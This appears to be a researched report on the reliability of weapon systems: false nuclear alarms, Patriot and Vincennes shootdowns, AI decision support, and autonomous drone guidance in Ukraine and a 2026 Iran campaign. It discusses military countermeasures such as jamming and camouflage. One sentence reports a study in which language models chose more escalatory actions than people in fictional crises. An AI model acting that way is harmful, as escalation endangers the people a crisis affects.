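The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody foresaw, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot stop an error from spreading. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions.

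Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more optimistic. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In these "high-reliability organisations", leaders put safety first, people and equipment back each other up, crews train constantly, and staff report small errors so that others can learn from them.

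In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. He saw the false alarms as symptoms of wider faults in the design of the command system. He thought officials were reluctant to learn from the false alarms and preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person who had loaded the wrong tape.

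Perrow's theory explains the origins of these alarms well, since all of them came from efforts to make the system more reliable. The false missile counts came from a message that NORAD sent to check its lines, the alarm of 6 June from an attempt to diagnose the previous one, and the error of 5 March from testing a new warning radar.

Refusing to pay for a test computer and sending crews to start their engines because of a display already known to be faulty are not habits of a high-reliability organisation. The Berkeley researchers could reply that none of the errors became an accident. Officers were able to catch them because they had separate lines from the sensors, and NORAD learned something between the errors, since it launched ten fighters in November 1979 and none in June 1980.

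The errors stayed small mainly because crews that had started engines could shut them down again, and any attack required many more decisions by senior people. A change of policy can remove such safeguards. Blair argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans came to include launching missiles while an enemy attack was still under way.

### How close the alarms came to war

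Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war in June 1980. Trained people had evaluated the data at every step, and only they could order a response. Brown had drawn the same conclusion about November 1979, telling Carter that the system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. Hart and Goldwater's count of four threat assessments contradicts the stronger claim, made in a Warrior Maven article, that no one has ever convened a threat conference, though they agree that no conference ever reached the president.

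Bowsher was more worried and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". By Robert Gates's account, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. and later reported that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely, partly because 2,200 resembles the numbers the faulty chip was producing.

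Sagan's main objection is that the alarms happened at fairly calm moments. A false alarm during a political crisis, or at the same time as a Soviet missile test, might have led officers to do more. The chance that an alarm is real depends on the base rate, as it does for a recognition program. Suppose a system is certain to report a real attack but also raises a convincing false alarm on one night in 1,000. If officers put the chance of an attack that night at one in a million, an alarm raises it to only about one in 1,000. If a crisis has already raised their estimate to one in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to about one in two.

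The other side could also respond to an alert triggered by a false alarm. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens and respond in kind, a defence official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

Hart and Goldwater are probably right about the two nights they investigated, but the good record does not show that the risk was acceptably low. By the 3/n rule, 147 possible threats without a disastrous decision show with 95% confidence that officers would make such a decision in fewer than about 2% of cases. At the 1979 and 1980 rate of possible threats, that still allows about two disastrous decisions a year. A longer record is better evidence, but even 60 years without an accidental nuclear launch would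 show, with the same confidence, only that such launches happen less than once every 20 years on average. Both calculations assume that future alarms will resemble past ones.

### AI in and around nuclear command

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said they will keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue that such promises leave much of the risk in place.

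States could use AI in nuclear warning and command systems, or in the vehicles that carry the weapons, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously. Chernavskikh and Palayer concentrate on AI in conventional forces, whose effect on nuclear risk is less obvious. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so a cyberattack on them during a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. AI that helps find mobile missiles and submarines could also make a state fear for its ability to retaliate, and tempt it to fire first.

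Decision-support software organises information, predicts events or recommends actions. AI can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws, but predicting what an enemy government intends is much harder. Leaders may nevertheless trust both kinds of prediction equally, particularly if they have little time and cannot see how the software reached its answer.

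Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 study in which language models often chose more escalatory actions than people did in fictional crises. Developers have since replaced those models with far more capable ones, so the study is poor evidence about current systems. The concern about time applies whichever model is used, because officers caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 by comparing sources and telephoning one another, and faster warfare would leave less time for such checks.

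Podvig adds that a telephone call may not help officers check an AI system's assessment either. In June 1980, SAC's officers could call NORAD, whose staff could look at the sensors and say that nothing was there. If an AI system had produced an overall assessment of the situation, NORAD's staff might not have known how it reached that assessment. SIPRI's researchers recommend training operators to cross-check information from several sources and systems, and requiring several people to authorise any nuclear use.

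### What carries over to conventional weapons

These cases show designers of autonomous weapons that a cross-check needs its own path from the sensor to the firing decision. In June 1980, every sensor gave correct readings, but the equipment that handled all of NORAD's outgoing messages introduced an error. SAC and the Pentagon caught it because they had lines that bypassed that equipment. Having both a camera and a radar protects a drone much less if one program interprets both, because a fault in that program can corrupt the whole result.

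The designer must also decide what the system does when its sensors give conflicting readings. NORAD's officers treated the fact that a working sensor had detected nothing as a reason to reject an alarm. A drone that attacked only when both of its sensors recognised a target would make fewer false engagements, but an enemy could protect a tank by defeating either sensor.

Separating test data from live data matters just as much for conventional weapons, because crews of air defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis also train on simulated targets. The errors of March 1980 suggest that a rule against mixing the two is not enough. A better safeguard is a test message that the weapon cannot interpret as a target, like the line check that NORAD adopted after June 1980.

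Armed forces should also record near misses. NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own equipment before June 1980, and its staff could only estimate that they occurred two or three times a year. A drone could log every object that nearly triggered an attack and what prevented the attack, which would give engineers far more data than the rare false engagements. But when a drone explodes on its target, the data is lost unless the drone has already transmitted it, which jamming may prevent.

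Only some autonomous weapons allow time to check a warning, as the nuclear systems did. NORAD needed between three and a half and eight minutes to reject the alarms of November 1979 and 6 June 1980, while the crew of a ship under missile attack may have seconds. A missile in its final dive cannot wait for a second check or turn back, but a drone circling over an area can do either, much as the bomber crews could shut down their engines.

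The officers' scepticism is harder to apply to autonomous weapons. An officer who dismissed every nuclear alarm in peacetime would have been right every time, but a ship's crew who dismissed every alarm in a war would soon lose the ship. The false displays of 1980 were also plainly implausible, with numbers that changed erratically and missiles that had landed without exploding. A recognition program that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can show a steady, plausible label with a high confidence score, which gives a supervisor far less reason to doubt it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence, makes such an error even harder to catch.

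There was also no enemy trying to cause these alarms. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack if someone had fed false data into the system first. They left the question open, and it cannot be settled from a peacetime record. In a conventional war, an opponent can try to feed false data to an autonomous weapon every day and watch how the weapon and its crew respond.

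## Investigations of accidents with automated air defences

Air defence crews rarely have time for the kind of telephone calls that exposed the false nuclear alarms. A missile may be only a minute or seconds away, so engineers have built systems in which a computer classifies radar contacts and either proposes an attack or starts one. Accidents with these systems form the longest record of automatic target selection in use. Investigators study only what went wrong, so their reports reveal much more about how these weapons fail than about how often.

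### Dhahran, 1991: a clock that ran for 100 hours

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was defending the air base there but did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

When a Patriot's radar detects something that could be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be a moment later. It then processes only the echoes from a small region, called the range gate, around that point. An object that appears inside the gate counts as a Scud, and the battery can engage it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the real missile.

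The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has an endless string of digits, much as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the string short. The computer scientist Robert Skeel worked out the stored value (Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*):

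0.1 × (1 − 2^−20) = 0.0999999046...

Each tick was therefore too short by about 0.0000000954 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticked 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

At 3,750 miles per hour, the speed GAO gives, a Scud covers about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table lists the shift as 687 metres, which implies a faster missile. The Army said a Patriot would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which GAO calculated would take about 20 hours. At either speed, the error was about five times what the battery could tolerate, so the battery had probably been unable to track Scuds for about 80 hours.

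Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. The Patriot's slow clock had been harmless because if both pulse times are too small by one part in a million, the difference between them is also wrong by only one part in a million. But Skeel found that engineers adapting the system to fast missiles had added a more accurate time conversion without inserting it everywhere the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole 0.34-second error in the result.

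The Patriot's designers expected it to be used in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In Saudi Arabia it faced missiles more than twice as fast and stayed in one place for days. After one hour of running, the radar's range gate was off by only 7 metres. Three thousand successful one-hour tests would therefore have supported a claim that a battery fails less than 1 time in 1,000 when it has been running for an hour, but not when it has been running for days.

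On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received data that Israeli commanders had recorded from their Patriots, showing a 20% shift after eight hours. American commanders had declined to record such data because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. Engineers released corrected software on 16 February, but nobody used the Israeli data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February the Army warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was, because officials assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

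The software error explains why the battery did not fire, but firing might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel notes serious doubts about how often Patriots hit Scuds.

### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

The Patriot has an automatic mode and a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each attack. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but ballistic missiles left too little time for manual control, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode after its apparent success in 1991.

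Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which gives the British inquiry's findings, reports that the Patriot system's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer based this on the aircraft's flight path and its lack of reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Programmers had made the classification criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them.

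The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons, so the crew could see the conclusion but not the reasons for it. They checked for an IFF reply, got none and fired.

Other safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this operating "autonomously", meaning cut off from other units.

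The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The ministry's figure is probably more accurate, since the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from both sides. A minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see, but the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

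The Patriot crews' training had concentrated on generic threats and hardly covered false alarms. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles. The Army's inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

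Hawley found that the main technical fault, the Patriot's misclassification of aircraft and missiles, had appeared in a series of operational tests. Developers had not fully fixed it, and the crews' training did not include a warning about it.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that people could review each engagement before launch. On 2 April a Patriot falsely reported a ballistic missile, probably because of radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that crews should prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at any current threat. A missile launched and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

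It is still unclear why the missile hit the F/A-18. Hawley reported in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18, but wrote in 2017 that the missile had switched on its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile that was not there and found the F/A-18. If the 2017 account is right, a computer that was better at telling aircraft from missiles would not have saved the pilot. The Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight.

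Both accidents involved human as well as machine failures. The British inquiry lists eight contributing factors, from the computer's criteria to the route that planners gave the Tornado. Formally, that attack was semi-autonomous, because the crew decided to fire. But Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and a system whose crew was trained to accept the icon comes close to that.

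### Successes and errors in 2003

The 2003 war is unusual in having figures for both successes and errors. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. It counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

Counting the two aircraft, there were 11 engagements, of which 18% were false. With so few cases, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The coalition flew 41,000 flights, so the same two errors amount to about one per 20,000 flights. Because about 60 batteries monitored those flights, the board estimates that Patriots had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft as a target.

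The percentages differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The same Patriot would have had a far better ratio in a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft, and the board says its largely automatic procedures suited that kind of war.

After the second shooting, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more false engagements, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask for permission. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriots were defending.

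Accounts differ on whether the Army has since fixed the causes. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) says the Army has corrected the problems in both the system and the training. Hawley, who had closer knowledge, reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of software meant to prevent them. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

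### Iran Air 655, 1988

In the Patriot shootings, people accepted incorrect output from the computer, but the computer on the cruiser USS Vincennes seems to have been correct. On 3 July 1988, while the ship was fighting Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf, its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system tracked the aircraft, but Captain Will Rogers III decided to attack it and ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard.

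The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the military's first account with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation.

| | First official account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400–475 mph |
| Height | 7,000–9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

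The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that the ship's computer records apparently showed the slower, climbing aircraft. Radar operators in their first battle had misread their screens and passed the error to the captain.

Fogarty's team found little fault with Aegis, which disappointed the system's critics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The Pentagon nevertheless decided to modify the displays that give operators critical information about approaching targets, the same newspaper reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. If the displays needed changing, they may well have contributed to the misreading, and the finding that Aegis worked then depends on not counting them as part of the system. The Navy also had an interest in that finding. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports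 that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis.

A test of the radar alone would have missed this failure, because the tracking data were good. To reproduce the conditions, testers would have had to simulate a boat attack on an inexperienced crew while airliners took off nearby, and the crew would still have known that no lives were at risk.

### The Oerlikon gun, 2007

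On 12 October 2007, a 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned at Lohatlha, a South African army training ground, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. Early reports suggested that a robot had gone out of control. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) passed on an account of a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun that fired hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty. The armed forces said they were investigating a possible software fault.

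The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament four days after the accident that the burst had lasted an eighth of a second. This conflicts with the account that the gun fired hundreds of shells, because no such gun can fire that many in that time. The board of inquiry concluded that a mechanical part had failed where the lever that selects hand or motor drive meets the mechanism that turns the gun, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the board and the police both ruled out software and negligence as causes.

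Although the armed forces were investigating themselves, the mechanical explanation is more credible, because the police agreed with it and technicians had finished repairing the gun just before the accident. The accident is therefore poor evidence about target selection, although people still cite it as a case of a robot choosing to kill. It better supports the case for retesting a weapon after a repair. The gun was in a line of eight standing 20 metres apart, on the first day these soldiers used live ammunition, so checking it without ammunition and away from other crews would have been much safer.

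### What the accidents have in common

| Accident | Conditions expected | Conditions met | What the crew lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran | A few hours at one site; slower targets | 100 hours at one site; Scuds | A sign that the range gate had moved |
| Tornado | Missile attacks; working IFF and data links | A friendly aircraft that gave no IFF reply | A wider picture of the airspace |
| F/A-18 | Real missile tracks | A false track from interference | A reminder that "ready" meant "fire" |
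| Iran Air 655 | Attacks on warships | An airliner during a gun battle | A quick check on a misread screen |
| Oerlikon | A sound turning mechanism | A mechanical fault after a repair | Time to react |

Only the failure at Dhahran resulted from the system running for a long time. Friendly or civilian aircraft were flying in the area in all three shootings, and missing links to other units mattered more in the Tornado shooting than in the other two. In each shooting, the people making the decision relied on a single picture of the situation and had no fast, independent way to check it. The officers who rejected the false nuclear alarms could check them through direct lines from the sensors.

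Telling crews to trust automated systems less would not have prevented all three shootings. More doubt might have saved the Tornado, but the crew of the Vincennes needed to pay more attention to the data their computer had recorded, because they had wrongly convinced themselves that the aircraft was a diving fighter.

### Operational risk

In his paper, Scharre proposes comparing such weapons by their operational risk, which combines the probability that a weapon behaves in a way its operator did not intend with the damage it can do before someone corrects it. That damage depends on the warhead, the surroundings, how fast and how far the weapon can attack, how much ammunition it carries and how soon a person can intervene.

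Suppose a drone that needs an operator's approval for each strike fails on 1 mission in 1,000, and the operator stops it after one false engagement. It averages 0.001 false engagements per mission. A second drone selects its own targets, carries ten missiles and has no radio link. It fails on only 1 mission in 5,000, but then fires all ten missiles at the wrong targets, averaging 0.002. The second drone fails a fifth as often but averages twice as many false engagements. If 50 copies of it share the flaw and meet the same conditions on one day, they can make 500 false engagements before anyone knows.

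The Patriot shootings fit this account fairly well. Each error destroyed one aircraft, and commanders changed the rules afterwards. But their first correction, putting launchers on standby, helped cause the second shooting ten days later. The time to corrective action must therefore be measured until a correction works, which may be much later than the first attempt.

The shooting down of Iran Air 655 shows the limits of human approval as a safeguard. A person approved the attack, and a single engagement killed 290 people. Scharre accepts that operators may notice a failure only after it happens, so their main value is in preventing the next one. This ability is very useful with a drone that carries ten missiles, but much less useful when the first mistake destroys an airliner.

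The damage at Dhahran cannot be estimated from the Patriot battery's ammunition and reach, because the battery did harm by failing to fire. The damage depended on where the Scud landed. An estimate of a defensive weapon's operational risk therefore has to include the attacks it lets through.

The Army had given Patriot crews the same drills, icons and advice to trust the system, so many other crews would probably have fired at the Tornado too. This weakens Scharre's argument that people are safer in large numbers because thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

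### Unintentional risk

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, looks at accidents more broadly. It draws on an expert meeting that included John Borrie and cites an earlier talk he gave on catastrophic accidents in complex systems. The paper defines an accident as a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at a time or place nobody intended. Its main argument is that making someone legally responsible for each attack will not prevent such accidents, because designers and operators cannot foresee everything a complex weapon will do.

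Like Perrow, UNIDIR warns that extra safeguards can themselves cause accidents. This happened with the F/A-18, where standby, an extra safeguard, changed the meaning of "ready" without the officer realising or remembering. In the Tornado case, however, either a working data link or the second set of IFF codes might have saved the crew, though both would have been redundant on most nights. Extra safeguards seem to help when they bring in independent information, and to be riskier when they add another setting for people to remember.

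UNIDIR also says that safety always competes with other aims. In 1991, American commanders left the data recorders off to keep their Patriots running, and each software update meant shutting down a battery for an hour or two when Scuds might be coming. These were reasonable choices in a war, but leaving the recorders off deprived the Army of data that could have exposed the clock error sooner.

The paper's boldest claim, taken from normal accident theory, is that accidents are inevitable in systems this complex. That may be true over many years and many weapons, but it describes these accidents poorly, because people had seen several of the causes beforehand. Israeli data showed the gate shifting two weeks before Dhahran. Operational tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying tracks, and exercises had shown IFF performing badly, which left the Defense Science Board "puzzled" that nobody had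 fixed it. Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and an investigator of the 2003 shootings later said that his paper had predicted everything that went wrong. Acting on some of those warnings would have taken years of work on software and training, but at Dhahran the Army needed only to tell crews to restart the system at least every 20 hours.

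## Combat data from Ukraine and the 2026 war with Iran

Accident investigations rarely record how many times a system worked. The war in Ukraine could provide that count, because both armies use thousands of attack drones every day and a growing share steer themselves at the end of the flight. The war has produced many performance figures, but nearly all come from people who fly the drones, sell them or shoot them down.

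### What the guidance automates

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, usually a small quadcopter that costs about €1,000. The pilot steers it by live video and crashes it into a target, but a jammer near the target can cut the link in the last seconds. The usual remedy is automatic terminal guidance, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. The pilot finds a target in the video and flips a switch. Software on the drone then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers until impact.

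Portable Russian jammers typically protect a radius of 200–300 metres. If the pilot locks on from 500 metres, the drone no longer needs its link when it enters that zone. At 100 km/h it covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, during which the pilot cannot correct it or call it off.

Because a person picks the target, these drones are semi-autonomous, and their hit rates are weak evidence of how well software selects targets. The Hornet, a US-developed drone with a range of over 200 km, may be more autonomous. Janes (2026) describes its tracking system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, whereas RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, writes that such drones home in "semi-autonomously". A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance. Outsiders can't tell how many of those attacks were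 autonomous because they can't see whether an operator had confirmed the target.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

Several other publications give figures for small drones. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, collects Ukrainian estimates. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) summarises a report by the journalist David Hambling. RBC-Ukraine reports early test results for a guidance module called TFL-1, and its article *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) covers a trial by Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology agency.

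| Figure | Who counted | What counted as success | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% without guidance, 70–80% with it | Soldiers and makers whom CSIS interviewed | A hit within a "reasonable radius" | None reported; several interviewees agreed |
| 20–50% for FPVs in general | Ukrainian sources | "Effectiveness", undefined | None reported |
| 80% with guidance | Developers | A hit | A unit commander's own trials were inconclusive |
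| 10 hits in 10 launches | Test data for TFL-1 | A hit on the chosen target | None reported |
| 6 of 7 makers passed | The ministry and Brave1 | At least 2 hits in 3 tries on a moving vehicle | The buyer ran the trial |

CSIS's figures suggest a large gain from guidance but are not quite consistent. The think tank says guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, yet a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is roughly fivefold. Its interviewees also estimated that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without guidance, so for them guidance would roughly double the success rate. "Michael", who commands the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, told Hambling that a skilled pilot with a well-configured drone can match the developers' figure of 80%. Guidance probably helps beginners most, which would be valuable to an army short of trained pilots.

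The trials are too small to show how reliable the modules are. A module that hits 74% of the time has a 5% chance of scoring ten out of ten. In the ministry's trial, each drone flew 2 km, locked on from more than 500 metres and attacked with the pilot's hands off the controls. A module that hits only half the time would pass that trial half the time, so the trial can eliminate modules that don't work but can't rank the rest. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports the ministry's other headline figure, a tenfold rise in strikes by AI-enabled drones. Without the number of launches, that rise could mean better guidance or just ten times as many guided drones.

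Drones that hit their target also often fail to disable it. The Small Wars Journal article cites data from Ukrainian special operators in which it took an average of 10 to 15 FPV drones to disable one heavily protected armoured vehicle, or a 7–10% chance per drone. *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, published by the London think tank RUSI, describes the nets, bar armour and padding that Russian vehicles now carry. Better guidance helps more drones reach such a vehicle but does not make their warheads more powerful.

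Finding targets seems to be harder for software than steering towards them. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the Russians camouflage them. CSIS, however, says the software can recognize targets despite camouflage and decoys that fool people. Matviyuk's account is more convincing, because makers seldom understate their products' performance and detectors in the laboratory also scored about a third lower on camouflaged vehicles.

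### Jamming and the pace of countermeasures

Hambling reports that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target. Guidance helps only those that get close enough to lock on. If half of 100 drones never get close enough and the software hits with 80% of the rest, 40 of the 100 launches hit. An "engagement success" of 70–80% is therefore more plausible as a rate per lock-on than per launch.

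Still, autonomy does appear to help against jamming. According to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, the problem has been largely solved for FPVs since 2025 and for longer-range drones since 2026. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, video intercepted by Russian forces shows a Ukrainian drone holding its lock after losing its signal. The video shows only one flight, but Russian forces had no reason to exaggerate the drone's performance.

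Many of Ukraine's long-range drones can navigate when satellite signals are jammed because they compare what their cameras see with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, 2026), but missiles and guns can still shoot them down. In June, Iryna Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, said that the success rate of its FP-1 drone had fallen from about 70% at first to 10% because Russian air defences had adapted. That drop raises the number of drones needed for ten successes from about 14 to 100. Aviation Week quotes her as seeing early signs of improvement but gives no details.

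Terekh didn't define success or say how long the fall took. But a manufacturer has little to gain from admitting such a fall, and Ukrainian officers gave RUSI's researchers a similar figure. According to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, about ten drones typically get through when 100–150 attack a well-defended site. Ukraine has become better at finding sites with no air defence, where the success rate must be much higher. A change of targets could therefore explain part of any change in the average.

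Yuriy Ignat, the spokesman for Ukraine's Air Force, said that Ukraine shot down about 40% of Russia's new jet-powered drones in July, when Russia began to use them heavily, and about 60% in August. The share that got past this countermeasure thus fell from about 60% to about 40% in roughly a month. UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones* takes the figure in its headline from the best recent days. The General Staff's three-month average, reported in UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*, is nearly 60%, and like the Air Force's figures it comes from the defender.

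The attacker can respond to interceptions by launching more drones. Russia launched 2,800 of the drones in August and over 3,500 in September. If Ukraine shot down 60% in both months, the number that got through still rose from 1,120 to over 1,400.

The measured hit rate also depends heavily on which drones and attacks are counted. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, calculated that about 17% of the drones Russia launched in December 2025 hit something. For strike drones alone, the figure was 28%. The overall rate fell to 5% in some very large attacks and reached 40–50% in attacks of 100–200 drones a day. A buyer who saw only one of these samples could misjudge the rate by as much as a factor of ten.

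Engineers can update a drone's software within weeks if its hardware stays the same. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, takes several weeks to a month to adapt its recognition module to a new type of drone. CSIS reports that engineers keep retraining recognition programs on recent combat images because Russian decoys and camouflage keep changing. They prefer small programs because they can retrain them quickly, though each new version needs some retesting before it flies. One American company found that changes requiring new radios or a new airframe take much longer.

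### Two American drones in Ukraine

Skydio built its X2, an unarmed reconnaissance drone, to meet US military requirements dating from the early 2010s. Those requirements were written for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies did little or no jamming, and the X2 used fixed radio frequencies. In 2022 Russian jammers cut its links and shortened its range, and it gained a poor reputation among Ukrainian troops. A drone could therefore pass verification against those requirements and still fail in Ukraine.

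According to CSIS, Skydio says it had warned about this problem. Its teams visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and helped design a successor, the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. Skydio has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. The company is the source for both the failure and the recovery, but it had no motive to invent the failure.

Shield AI tested its V-BAT more carefully in 2024, first flying the drone on a Ukrainian range against seven jammers at once. Ukrainian forces then sent it 95 km into contested territory, where it found a Russian air defence battery and passed on the coordinates for a rocket strike. Ukraine ordered more than 200. Testing against realistic jamming before a combat mission was sensible, but one successful mission with the maker's engineers on hand can't establish a failure rate. Reuters later reported that the V-BAT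 crashed frequently.

### Software that proposed targets in Iran

The US air and missile campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar data and other intelligence. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), planners can use it to do days of work in minutes.

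Maven proposes and ranks targets but does not launch weapons. Officers decide which targets to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The weapons in these accounts didn't select targets either. A Tomahawk cruise missile, for instance, flies to coordinates that people have given it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) concludes that such software greatly increased the speed and scale of US strikes in Iran, while drones still need a lot of help from their pilots. The campaign therefore provides evidence about decision support but very little about weapons that select their own targets.

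Public data on Maven's accuracy are old. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven identified fewer than 30% correctly. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so these figures may not describe the version in use in 2026.

### The school in Minab

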